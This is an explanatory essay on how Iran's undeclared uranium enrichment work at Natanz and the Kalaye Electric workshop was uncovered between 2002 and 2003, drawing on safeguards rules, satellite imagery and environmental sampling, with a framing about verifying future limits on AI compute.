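# How Iran's Undeclared Enrichment Sites at Natanz and Fordow Were Found, and What This Teaches About Finding Hidden AI Compute

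## What an enrichment plant is and what Iran had to declare

Iran built two uranium enrichment plants without telling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The first, near Natanz, became public in August 2002. The second, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, became public in September 2009. Inspectors were working at Iran's declared sites throughout this period, but their visits there did not uncover either plant.

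People who study artificial intelligence have since taken an interest in this history because, if states ever agree to limit the training of large AI models, someone will have to check that nobody is running an unlisted data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws on the nuclear record, partly because such a treaty might require states to disclose where their data centres are, much as nearly all states already disclose their nuclear energy sites. Natanz and Fordow raise the question of whether such a list can be trusted. Understanding the two cases requires knowing what the plants do and what Iran had promised to report about them.

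### Centrifuges, cascades and separative work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs depend on. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while a weapon takes at least 90 percent, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

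A separate conversion plant first turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. The gas then goes into a centrifuge, a cylinder spinning at very high speed. Molecules carrying uranium-238 drift towards the wall and those carrying uranium-235 collect nearer the middle, and the machine draws off two streams, one a little richer in uranium-235 and one a little poorer. The two kinds of molecule differ in mass by less than one percent, so a single pass separates them only slightly. Barzashka and Oelrich point out in *Enrichment Cascades* that no existing centrifuge can get from natural uranium to reactor fuel by itself. Each machine also handles only a trickle of gas. Engineers therefore pipe centrifuges together into cascades, and a plant usually holds thousands of machines. Machines in series raise the concentration step by step, and machines in parallel increase the amount of gas processed.

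The standard measure of how much enrichment a plant performs is the separative work unit (SWU). It expresses the effort of splitting a batch of uranium into a richer part and a poorer part. For $F$ kilograms of feed, $P$ of product and $W$ of waste (the industry calls it tails), with uranium-235 fractions $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_W$, the formula is

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

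Physicists chose the function $V$ so that the result depends only on amounts and concentrations, whatever machine does the separating.

Roughly three-quarters of the work of making weapon material is done by the time the uranium is fit for a power reactor, which explains most of the worry about enrichment. By this formula, a plant that starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its tails needs about 5.3 SWU to make a kilogram of 4 percent reactor fuel and about 193 SWU to make a kilogram of 90 percent weapon material. Most of the 193 SWU goes on the early steps, when the plant has to process a large mass of nearly natural uranium. Producing 27 kilograms of the 4 percent material takes about 143 SWU, and turning that into one kilogram at 90 percent takes only about 50 more. The tails from this second pass are about as rich as natural uranium, so the plant can use them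 as feed again.

Enrichment companies such as the American firm Centrus Energy define uranium enriched below 20 percent as low-enriched (LEU) and uranium at or above that level as highly enriched (HEU). The same centrifuges can make either, depending on how the operator connects them, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology* explains. Even making HEU does not prove what a state intends, since certain reactors use it as fuel (Congressional Research Service, 2019). An outsider who saw a hall of centrifuges would therefore still be unsure of its purpose. Whether the hall is legal depends largely on whether its owner reported it.

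### What Iran owed the inspectors

Iran is a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection. A safeguards agreement between each state and the IAEA sets out what the state must declare and what inspectors may check. Iran's agreement entered into force on 15 May 1974. *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) covers "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" in the country. Iran had to report its stocks of this material and every change in them. It also had to supply design information for each facility: its purpose, capacity, location and layout, and how material would flow through it.

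On a routine visit, inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities and look at the accounting records. The system did not cover mines or ore-processing works. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere if it judged Iran's information inadequate, but it had to consult Iran first, and it could visit further locations only if Iran agreed or the IAEA won a dispute about access. When the IAEA's Board of Governors, the committee of member states that oversees the inspectors, called for such access in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and the Board took the matter to the UN Security Council.

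Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a companion document to the agreement, sets how early a state must announce a new facility. In the original version, which bound Iran from 1976, the deadline was 180 days before nuclear material first entered the building. A state could therefore build the halls and install the machines before it had to tell the IAEA about them. This left inspectors too little time to plan their work, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2009), and in 1992 the Board approved a replacement. Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build or authorises building, whichever comes first.

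The change took effect one state at a time, through exchanges of letters (IAEA, 2022). Iran kept the old rule until 26 February 2003, and its 2007 attempt to return to that rule started a legal dispute that matters for Fordow.

Iran planned to start the pilot plant at Natanz in June 2003, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a report to the Board. If uranium was to arrive on that schedule, the old rule's 180-day deadline fell in December 2002, about four months after the site had become public. The same report lists Iran's failures to meet its obligations, which concern unreported uranium, the places that handled it, and late information on other facilities and waste stores. The list does not include the construction of Natanz. Under the old rule, then, a state could hide a large enrichment plant for years without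 missing its reporting deadline. Modified Code 3.1 closes that gap. Where it applies, a photograph of an unreported enrichment hall under construction is evidence of a violation. Under the old rule it was not, because the state might still declare the hall on time.

Neither version of Code 3.1 gave inspectors a right to search for undeclared sites, and neither covered the industry that supplies a plant. Iran did not have to declare a workshop that makes centrifuge parts, because such a workshop is not a nuclear facility under the agreement.

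The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997, closes some of the remaining gaps. A state that adopts it must disclose its fuel-cycle research, the whole chain from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and its manufacture and export of nuclear-related equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The manufacturing disclosures cover centrifuge workshops. Inspectors gain short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site, and they may visit other places to resolve an inconsistency or look for undeclared work. They may also take environmental samples outside the declared locations. They wipe surfaces, and laboratories analyse the particles to learn what nuclear material was once there.

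These measures apply only to states that accept them. By the Acronym Institute's count, only 35 states had brought a protocol into force as of June 2003, and Iran was not among them. Iran agreed by the end of that year to apply the measures while entry into force was pending. Under a protocol the list is much longer, but the state still writes it, and inspectors who want to go beyond it need some idea of where to look.

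### Correct lists and complete lists

An inspector can ask whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the sites and stocks it lists match what is physically there, and whether it is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Inspectors have good tools for checking correctness. They weigh and measure material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the operator's books. Under Iran's agreement, they formally report how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting area, with a margin of error.

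Such a figure, however small, is silent about places outside the accounting areas. Imagine two countries that have each declared ten nuclear sites. The first has ten. The second has those ten plus a hidden centrifuge plant, which runs on uranium that never entered the books. Inspectors go through all ten declared sites in each country and make no mistakes. Every gram is where it should be. They will write the same report about both countries, because nothing they measured depends on whether an eleventh site exists. Doubling the number of visits or buying better scales would not help. (If the hidden plant drew its uranium from a declared site, the accounts there might well reveal the loss, which is a reason for a careful violator to find another supply. And a search that could have found the plant, and did not, is a different sort of evidence that does lower the odds somewhat.)

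Iran's records had a gap of this kind. In February 2003 it acknowledged that it had imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991, including 1,000 kilograms already in the form of uranium hexafluoride, and had never reported it. The IAEA had raised the matter with Iran after the supplying state confirmed the transfers in response to repeated enquiries. Iran argued that the quantity was too small to require a report. The IAEA replied that the threshold Iran cited only determines which imports a state must announce in advance, and that Iran had to report the material whatever the amount.

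Legally, the IAEA's job has always included checking that a state's declarations are complete. The diplomats who negotiated the model for these agreements around 1970 rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material the state had reported. In practice, inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites for about twenty years. In 1991 Iraq, a state under safeguards, turned out to have a clandestine weapons programme, and in the following years the Board affirmed several times that inspectors must also check for completeness. Baker, reviewing the record, concludes that the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, though other means exposed the associated weapon programmes, or states abandoned them, before any produced a bomb. He knows of no major failure where an Additional Protocol is in force, which is encouraging, although the record can't include plants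 that nobody has found yet.

The IAEA declares a country free of undeclared nuclear activity only if the country has both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. At the end of 2022 it had drawn that conclusion for 74 countries, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). In June 2003, it told its Board that without a protocol its ability to give credible assurances about Iran was "limited".

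### What Iran's list left out

In September 2002, Iran's list had ten facilities. Three were a research reactor and a laboratory for making medical and industrial isotopes, both in Tehran, and the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The other seven were at Esfahan: a miniature reactor, three other small research assemblies (one already decommissioned), a fuel fabrication laboratory, a uranium chemistry laboratory, and a large uranium conversion plant that Iran had declared in 2000 and was still building. The list did not include any enrichment plant, anything at Natanz, or the Tehran laboratories that were storing the uranium from 1991.

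This omission amounted to a declaration of absence, a claim that the state has no undeclared facility or material. Iran did not need to say explicitly that it was not enriching uranium or preparing to, because anyone who took the list as a full account of its nuclear sites would have concluded as much. The old Code 3.1 weakens the inference, because a missing entry could mean either that Iran had no such plant or that the plant was not yet due for reporting. The omission was also odd given that Iran had declared the Esfahan conversion plant, which was meant partly to make uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into a centrifuge plant. A state can ship the gas abroad for enrichment, so this was not proof of an undeclared enrichment plant, but it was a reason to ask where the gas was going.

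A list lets inspectors do little more than ask questions. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Board in 1991 that inspectors could not search a whole country blindly, and that when a state conceals something, they need information from elsewhere about where to look. Satellite images can show construction with features that suggest its purpose (a construction signature), such as large underground halls being built. Purchases leave records with suppliers, shippers and customs offices, which may show that a company with no obvious need for centrifuge parts is buying them. Insiders, or exiles in touch with them, can name a place and say what it is for, although they may have motives of their own. Environmental samples can show that enriched uranium was once in a room where the owner says there was none. Documents such as drawings, contracts and internal orders can show what officials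 planned and when, if someone can authenticate them.

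## Natanz: suspected by intelligence agencies, announced by exiles in 2002

Iran started building near Natanz, about 40 kilometres south-east of Kashan, around 2000. It had spent more than a decade trying to acquire the means to make its own reactor fuel. *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (Rouhani, 2005) is a frank account of the effort, given to an Iranian audience by Hassan Rouhani, who took charge of Iran's nuclear negotiations in 2003. He says that the Soviet Union and China would not supply the technology, that Iran then went to the black market, and that in 1999 or 2000 it gave its Atomic Energy Organization new money and excused it from the usual spending rules. He also says that Iran wanted to keep the work secret for a while, partly because Western governments might otherwise have blocked its supplies, but that everyone involved knew it would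 come out eventually.

### What US agencies knew before August 2002

A pit large enough for two buried halls is hard to hide from a reconnaissance satellite. The most detailed account of who was watching the site is the journalist Mark Hibbs's article in the trade publication *Nuclear Fuel* of 23 December 2002. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) reproduces its main passages.

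Western officials told Hibbs that analysts at US intelligence agencies and national laboratories had increasingly suspected for about a year, since around late 2001, that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Some reactors need heavy water, but ordinary power reactors like Iran's at Bushehr do not. The analysts relied partly on high-resolution reconnaissance images and partly on information about what Iran was buying. Around June 2002, about six months before the article, the United States gave the IAEA a limited part of these findings, including the precise coordinates of both sites. The IAEA then had a handful of people in Vienna study commercial satellite photographs of the sites.

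All of this comes from officials whom Hibbs did not name, though it has some support. Lewis adds that Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, confirmed the six-month figure to the Associated Press that same December. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*, put the briefing nearly three months before the exiles' press conference, which would be the second half of May. They still write that it "reportedly" took place, even though Pierre Goldschmidt ran the IAEA's safeguards department at the time.

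However, the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS, 2003), the Washington research group that published the first pictures of the site, wrote that the IAEA did not know about Natanz until the exiles spoke. ISIS gave no basis for this, and it seems to conflict with what ElBaradei reportedly told the Associated Press. The earlier briefing probably happened, but it is much less clear what the IAEA concluded from it before August. According to ISIS, the IAEA itself concluded in the autumn that Natanz was an enrichment plant.

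### The press conference

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile opposition group whose main member organisation is the Mojahedin-e Khalq (MEK), held a press conference in Washington. Its US representative, Alireza Jafarzadeh, said Iran was building two secret nuclear sites. According to Al Bawaba's news report the next day, *Opposition group* (2002), the group described a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak, and cited sources inside the Iranian government.

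The National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), a fuller written version of the announcement, is dated 1 December. It places Natanz 40 kilometres south-east of Kashan and describes two halls of about 2.5 hectares each, some 8 metres underground, behind concrete 2.5 metres thick. It names two construction companies, puts the cost so far at 950 billion rials, and identifies a front company, Kala Electric, that bought equipment for the project. It also says Iran was passing the work off as an anti-desertification project. The group said it had added new information since August, so the document doesn't show how much of this detail the group had at the press conference.

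Much of the exiles' physical description was accurate. ISIS later found the two halls where the exiles had said they were and measured them at about 3.2 hectares each, somewhat larger than the exiles had reported.

The NCRI probably did not know what the halls at Natanz were for. The December text says that Iran built the site "for the production of nuclear fuel and supplying the reactors". ISIS and others took this to mean fuel fabrication, in which a factory presses uranium into pellets and seals them in metal rods. Unlike enrichment, fabrication does not change the share of uranium-235, so it brings a state no closer to weapon material. The phrase is loose enough to include enrichment, which is one of the steps in producing reactor fuel. But the document's account of Natanz never uses the words "enrichment" or "centrifuge", and the NCRI, which was accusing Iran of building nuclear weapons,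 had every reason to use them if it knew they were true.

The US government did not correct the description, although by Hibbs's account it had suspected an enrichment plant for months. A State Department spokesman said that day he could not comment because the allegations involved intelligence matters, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran* (2003).

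### Reading the satellite image

The exiles' directions were crude, but they were good enough for ISIS to find a picture of the site, taken on 16 September 2002, in DigitalGlobe's commercial image archive. ISIS published the picture on 12 December, and CNN broadcast it.

The accompanying assessment, ISIS (2002), called a fuel fabrication plant unlikely and said that the site "possibly has a uranium enrichment plant". If so, it said, "the nature of the buildings" made gas centrifuges the most likely method. ISIS did not explain what it saw in the buildings, and it said that it had also used sources other than the image. CNN (2002) reported that US intelligence officials also believed Natanz was an enrichment plant, so ISIS may have had help from people who had seen better images.

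Three months later, a longer analysis, *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003), compared the September picture with one from February 2003. The most conspicuous structures are two underground halls, each about 190 by 170 metres, with a smaller service building beside them. The halls' walls are thick enough to stand out in a satellite image, and US officials quoted in press reports said they were more than two metres thick. A road runs down to the halls through a tunnel entrance whose shape seems to protect the plant from a direct bomb hit. Above ground, a separate fence encloses six large buildings with no skylights or exhausts on their main roofs. Two of the six look identical, and each pair of buildings has its own air-conditioning system.

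Some of these features help show what the site was for, while others show only how much Iran valued it. Thick walls and burial show that the owner expects an air attack, but a command bunker or missile store might have them too. The floor area is more telling, because a production plant needs room for thousands of centrifuges in long, repetitive rows, and a pair of enormous matching halls fits that need. Sealed buildings with their own air conditioning suit the assembly of delicate machines. No single feature is conclusive. Iran's own list narrows the possibilities more than the walls do, because it included a plant at Esfahan to make gas for centrifuges but nowhere to enrich it.

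The later analysis also had an advantage over the December one, because IAEA officials had been inside the site by March 2003. Some of what Albright and Hinderstein say about the surface buildings, such as which one held the pilot plant, can't have come from the pictures. Their reading partly explains, in hindsight, why the site looked as it did.

The floor area also allowed a rough estimate of capacity. Albright and Hinderstein assumed about one square metre per centrifuge, which gives room for some 50,000 machines in 60,000 square metres. At up to 5 SWU per machine per year, the finished plant could perform up to 250,000 SWU a year. Iran had announced plans for 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power, which would require about 600,000 SWU a year. The halls were therefore, if anything, too small for the civilian programme Iran described, though far bigger than a weapons programme needed. Albright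 and Hinderstein accepted that this supported Iran's explanation, but noted that 10,000 SWU a year, 4 percent of the plant's capacity, would make enough HEU for three weapons annually. They added that a country able to build 50,000 centrifuges could equip a second, hidden plant with a few thousand of them.

The date of the picture mattered because in September the halls were still open to the sky, so the thickness of the walls and the interior of the service building were visible from above. By February a roof covered almost all of the service building, and cranes and cement trucks were at work on the roofs of the two big halls. Once earth covered the roofs, a new image would have shown much less. The archive still held the September image, but ISIS needed the exiles' directions to know where in the archive to look.

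### Who found Natanz?

Arguments over credit for exposing Natanz tend to confuse whether US agencies knew about the site before the press conference with whether the exiles found out about it on their own.

The evidence that US agencies knew first is fairly strong, even without a declassified document. The best evidence is Hibbs's article, because it appeared in December 2002, before the argument over credit became political, and because it gives details such as the coordinates and the work in Vienna. US officials have since said similar things in public. The arms control analyst Paul Kerr collected several of their statements on the same blog. He notes in *Exiles and Iran Intel* that Colin Powell, then Secretary of State, said in March 2003 that the United States had shared intelligence with the IAEA. Intelligence sources later told *Newsweek* that US agencies had reported the same information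 in classified form well before the exiles announced it.

The most often quoted statement, by George Tenet, then director of the CIA, fits with Hibbs's account but adds little to it. In a February 2004 speech, Tenet said it was "flat wrong" to claim that the Iranian opposition had surprised the agency. But the speech, *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Tenet, 2004), never mentions Natanz. Tenet said he could not go into detail, and he referred to opposition reports from "last year", which would be 2003, not 2002. That may have been a slip, or he may have had other reports in mind. He was also defending his agency's reputation. David Kay, who had led the search for banned weapons in Iraq, had just told Congress that almost everyone had been wrong about them, and the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq* reported that Tenet's speech was a hurried reply.

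Politicians have further confused the record. President George W. Bush told reporters that the world learned of Iran's programme because "a dissident group pointed it out". John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence, made a similar remark in 2007, which the NCRI publicised in a press release. Lewis (2007) responded in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* by repeating the sequence of events from Hibbs. Bush's words are compatible with that sequence, since a group can be the first to tell the public something that intelligence agencies already know.

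Lewis goes further, on thinner evidence, and argues that the exiles were passing on second-hand information. In his view, someone leaked the US findings to them at about the time of the IAEA briefing, and they then got the details wrong in public. He names no leaker and cites no one who saw a leak. He infers it from the timing, since the press conference followed the briefing by a few weeks or months, and from the exiles' mistake about the plant's purpose.

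The mistake does not help him much. By Hibbs's account US analysts suspected enrichment, so a full leak of their findings should have produced the word "enrichment". A partial leak, perhaps only the location, would explain the error. But so would informants who had watched the building work from outside, or who knew the contractors and managers but had never heard what the halls were for. The December document reads rather like that. It has company names, budget figures, a managing director and a visit by a former prime minister, none of which shows up in a satellite photograph. (An intelligence service with its own spies in Iran might have supplied such things too.)

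The NCRI says its defence committee did extensive research with the help of the MEK's command inside Iran. It offered no evidence that outsiders could check, and it had an obvious interest in appearing to have sources close to the government. Its account gets some support from an unlikely source, a 2004 speech by Rouhani that Kerr quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *More on NCRI and Iran* (2006). Rouhani said that MEK members had travelled in and out of the Natanz area, taken photographs and gathered information by telephone. He also said that one or two employees of Iran's atomic energy agency had spied for other countries and photographed the digging, and that the West had used satellites. He mentioned a different cover story for the site, that it was to be a wheat silo.

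Rouhani had no wish to flatter the MEK, whose members he called by a standard Iranian term of abuse. He may have been repeating the findings of an internal investigation, which could have been wrong, and blaming a foreign spy is convenient for an official whose secret has come out. Still, he is the only person on record who described several channels from inside the Iranian government. His account doesn't depend on a single discoverer, and it fits everything Hibbs reported.

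The Christian Science Monitor says it is "widely believed" that Israeli intelligence gave the MEK its evidence, but doesn't say who believes this or why. The same passage wrongly says the exiles announced a heavy water reactor at Arak; they announced a plant to produce heavy water. The claim about Israel is plausible, since Israel had the motive and may well have had the information, but nothing in the public record makes it more than plausible.

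### The Khan network as a source

If US analysts suspected enrichment before anyone had published a picture of the site, they probably had evidence besides the excavation itself. Hibbs mentions procurement information. It may have come from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge technology to several governments.

In his 2004 speech, Tenet claimed a success against the network. He said US and British officers had pieced together a picture of its scientists, front companies, finances and factories on three continents. He also said spies had penetrated it over several years and confirmed that it was delivering centrifuges for enriching uranium. He named Iran and North Korea among the countries it had offered its goods to.

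Someone inside a supplier's business could learn that a customer was buying centrifuge drawings or parts, and might see the size of an order. From this, analysts could expect an enrichment programme and know roughly what kind of machine it would use, but not necessarily where the
customer meant to put the plant. Satellite images could show the location but would leave the purpose uncertain. With both sources, analysts could reach something close to the judgement that Hibbs attributes to those in the US: a centrifuge customer is digging two very large halls near Natanz, so the halls are probably for centrifuges.

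There is reasonably firm evidence that US intelligence penetrated Khan's network at some point. The CIA's director said so publicly and credited the penetration with the interception of centrifuge parts on their way to Libya in 2003. There is less evidence that it began early enough to matter for Natanz. Lewis, on Arms Control Wonk, cites the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* for the claim that US intelligence recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the network, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers. Lewis calls this the last piece of the puzzle. He says it would also help explain why the Clinton administration worked so hard to stop foreign help for Iran's uranium conversion plant at Esfahan, and why official US reports before August 2002 warned that Iran was using its civilian programme to justify acquiring fuel-cycle technology.

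Those reports show that Washington suspected a programme, but not that it had found a site. No public source says that Tinner, or anyone else in Khan's network, told US intelligence about Natanz. Tenet doesn't say so, and Hibbs's officials did not say where their procurement data came from. Lewis inferred the connection, which is a sensible guess.

### From an allegation to a visit

Before August 2002, the United States acted on what it knew only in private, by briefing the IAEA. The briefing led to no public questioning of Iran, no Iranian admission and no inspection. Several member states had briefed the IAEA about possible undeclared Iranian work since the early 1990s, as Gerami and Goldschmidt recount, but the agency could not check their claims unless Iran let its inspectors in.

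At the IAEA's annual conference in September 2002, a month after the exiles' press conference, ElBaradei asked Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, to confirm whether Iran was building a large underground nuclear facility at Natanz. The IAEA's report describes this as a question about what the media had reported in August and does not mention an American briefing. The exiles had given ElBaradei a public claim he could cite without vouching for it or revealing what a member state had told him in confidence. Rouhani also recalls that the uproar in the Western press led the IAEA to ask its questions.

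The IAEA might have raised the matter even without the press conference. By August it had held the coordinates for only two or three months, its staff were still studying pictures, and the September conference was a natural occasion for ElBaradei to bring it up. But publicity clearly changed how Iran could respond. Aghazadeh did not deny that there was a site. He gave some information about Iran's plans for producing fuel and agreed that ElBaradei could visit later in the year.

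Iran then postponed the visit from October to December, and again to February. Its agreements did not oblige it to let the IAEA see either site at that stage. The delay gave its builders about four more months, in which they put up much of the roofing.

The December pictures brought a second round of pressure. Until then the US government had been briefing in private; the headline of Hibbs's article mentions an October briefing to the Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports. On 13 December, the day after ISIS released its images, the State Department spokesman Richard Boucher told reporters that a plant like the one at Natanz could produce HEU for weapons, and that Iran was trying to conceal its work by hardening and burying parts of the facilities. Iran acknowledged that both sites were nuclear but said they were peaceful. On 9 February 2003 President Mohammad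 Khatami described Iran's fuel programme on television, including the enrichment plant at Natanz, and ElBaradei arrived twelve days later.

The commercial photograph was not as good as a classified one, but its owners could show it to everybody. Journalists could broadcast it, other governments could judge it for themselves, and US officials could discuss the site without revealing what their own satellites had photographed. By the end of the February visit, Iran had declared the site and agreed to accept Modified Code 3.1, but the publicity did not stop the work there.

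### What the inspectors saw

Before the visit, some officials in Vienna worried about embarrassment. One told Hibbs that the halls might be empty, and wondered what ElBaradei could then tell the world. The available information suggested that it would be years before an enrichment plant could operate there.

ElBaradei toured Natanz on 21 February 2003 with the head of safeguards and saw two plants, a large underground one still under construction and a nearly finished pilot plant in the fenced buildings on the surface. Iran told him that it had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges in the pilot plant and would install the rest by the end of the year. Albright and Hinderstein, writing three weeks later, say that the visitors saw about 160 centrifuges running in a cascade, without uranium, and components for another 1,000. The underground plant would hold more than 50,000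 centrifuges, and Iran expected to start installing them in early 2005. The 50,000 figure agrees with the estimate from floor area, but ISIS published its estimate after the visit and may have heard the number first.

Albright and Hinderstein used 5 SWU a year as the upper limit for each machine. At that rate, a cascade of 160 centrifuges would perform 800 SWU a year, enough for about 4 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The full pilot plant of 1,000 machines could in principle make about 26 kilograms a year, more than they estimated one weapon would need. Iran's early machines may have fallen well short of 5 SWU.

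A State Department official told Kerr that the IAEA team was "taken aback" by how far Iran had got. Outsiders had worked out where the plant was and mostly what it was for, but they misjudged its progress because the big excavation, which satellites could observe, was years from completion, while the most advanced work was going on inside ordinary-looking buildings with solid roofs. Kerr suggests that US agencies either did not know how much Iran had installed or did not tell the IAEA.

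When the exiles spoke in August 2002, Iran had not broken its reporting duty, as far as anyone could show, because the deadline under the old Code 3.1 was still months away. By the following spring, this was less clear. A June 2003 start implied a deadline in December 2002, and Iran declared the plant only in February 2003. The IAEA did not say why it left this off its list of Iran's failures, but Iran had described the June start as single-machine tests, and the deadline depends on when uranium arrives.

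In May 2003, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that keeping Natanz secret was not a violation if Iran had run no nuclear material through the centrifuges there. Iran said it had used none in centrifuge work anywhere in the country. It told the IAEA that design work had begun about five years earlier and had relied on computer modelling and on spinning rotors either empty or with an inert gas. The IAEA wanted to know how Iran could have built a working cascade without ever testing it with uranium, and asked to take samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Uranium particles found there soon afterwards contradicted Iran's account.

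## Kalaye Electric: a denial contradicted by uranium particles in 2003

The Kalaye Electric Company belonged to Iran's Atomic Energy Organization and had a workshop in Tehran. According to a review that the IAEA gave its Board in November 2004, Iran moved its centrifuge research to the workshop in 1995 and assembled and tested machines there from 1997 to 2002. Iran moved the research to Natanz in 2002. When inspectors asked about the workshop in February 2003, the work there had already ended, so they were mostly looking for traces of it.

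### The watch factory

At their August 2002 press conference, the exiles had said that front companies were buying equipment for Natanz and Arak, according to Gerami and Goldschmidt. The exiles' written account listed Kalaye as one of these companies, under the name Kala Electric. On 20 February 2003, the day before ElBaradei toured Natanz, the NCRI held another press conference in Washington and gave directions to what it called an enrichment project near Ab-Ali, outside Tehran. In *IRAN / NUCLEAR (L-O)*, a Voice of America dispatch, Baragona (2003) quotes the group's representative, Soona Samsami, as saying that the site was registered as a watch-making factory.

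The dispatch does not name the company. But the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*, published that November, describes Kalaye Electric as a small complex "that had been identified as a watch factory", so the exiles very probably meant the same place. The reported locations differ, though, since the newspaper puts the complex north-west of Tehran and Ab-Ali lies to the east.

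During ElBaradei's visit, the IAEA's head of safeguards asked the Iranians about "information in open sources" on possible enrichment work at Kalaye. The IAEA did not name the sources. The exiles are the obvious candidates, though the agency may also have had private tips it preferred not to cite.

Iranian officials admitted that the workshop had made centrifuge parts, but denied that anyone had used nuclear material in centrifuge work there or anywhere else in Iran. They said the programme had begun in 1997 and was Iran's own, based on scientific publications and patents.

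Iran did not have to declare a workshop that only made parts, so the central question was whether any centrifuge there had ever contained uranium. If Iran had fed even a little uranium hexafluoride (UF6) into a centrifuge at Kalaye, it should have reported using the gas, and probably declared the workshop as well.

### Six months to get a sample

Iran at first refused to let inspectors in, arguing that it had to allow such visits and sampling only under an Additional Protocol, which it had not yet accepted. In March it opened part of the site but kept one building closed, and officials told the inspectors that the building was used for storage and no keys were available. In May inspectors saw the whole workshop but could not take samples. ElBaradei asked again that month. In July Iran refused once more, saying it needed time to propose a comprehensive solution to all the enrichment questions.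 The inspectors took their samples during a visit from 9 to 12 August, nearly six months after they had first raised the matter.

Inspectors noticed that the building had undergone "considerable modification" since March, which Iran attributed to converting a storage facility into a laboratory. The IAEA warned its Board that the work might affect the accuracy of the samples. In a November 2004 review, it wrote that Iran had renovated part of the workshop "in order to prevent detection of the use of nuclear material". Iran had also dismantled the test equipment and moved it to Pars Trash, another company in Tehran that belonged to the Atomic Energy Organization. The IAEA dated the dismantling to the end of 2002 in its November 2003 report, but to the spring of 2003 in a February 2004 report. If the later date is right, some of the equipment may still have been behind the locked door in March.

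While Iran was keeping inspectors from taking samples at Kalaye, other evidence was casting doubt on its account. In March inspectors checked the cylinders of UF6 that Iran had secretly imported in 1991. One was lighter than Iran had declared, and 1.9 kilograms were missing from the two smaller cylinders. Iran blamed leaking valves, and later added that the gas might have evaporated in a storage area that reached 55°C in summer.

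In June, IAEA centrifuge experts concluded that the machines at Natanz were recognisably an early European design, and that nobody could have reached that level of development from published information and simulations without testing centrifuges with UF6. Iran also changed its account of its tests. It first said it had spun some rotors in an inert gas, but by August it said it had used no gas at all, a reversal the Arms Control Association pointed out at the time.

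The third problem came from swipe samples taken at the Natanz pilot plant. On 11 June the IAEA told Iran that they contained particles of HEU. Iran had not yet fed any uranium into the plant, and its declared inventory included no HEU.

### What a particle can show

Laboratories search the inspectors' wipes for uranium particles and measure the share of uranium-235 in them. In natural uranium that share is about 0.7 percent, practically the same everywhere on Earth, and ordinary chemical processing, such as converting uranium into another compound, barely changes it. A particle with 4 or 40 percent uranium-235 has therefore been through an enrichment plant, and a particle well below 0.7 percent is waste from enrichment. But the measurement does not show where the enrichment took place or how the particle got onto the wiped surface.

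To narrow that down, inspectors look at where the particles lie and compare them with other particles. They had sampled the Natanz pilot plant before it received any uranium to get a baseline for later results. At a working plant, they can check the operator's account against the range of enrichment levels in the particles. IAEA (2008) reports that samples from Natanz contained uranium with 0.4 to 4.0 percent U-235, which fitted Iran's declaration that it was enriching to no more than 4.7 percent.

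Comparison with samples from other countries can also clear a state. In 2003 inspectors found depleted uranium, which has less than the natural share of uranium-235, in shielded cells at a Tehran research reactor. Iran suggested it came from containers supplied from abroad. The IAEA compared the particles with samples from the countries Iran had named and concluded that they "could have originated" there. The IAEA chose this careful wording because two places can handle uranium of the same composition, so a match is weaker evidence for a source than a mismatch is against it.

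Particles spread when people move contaminated equipment. An official quoted in Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet* said Iran had moved a lot of this equipment, so inspectors should expect contamination at the new sites and would learn little from finding it. This spread makes uranium work hard to hide, but it also makes the traces harder to interpret.

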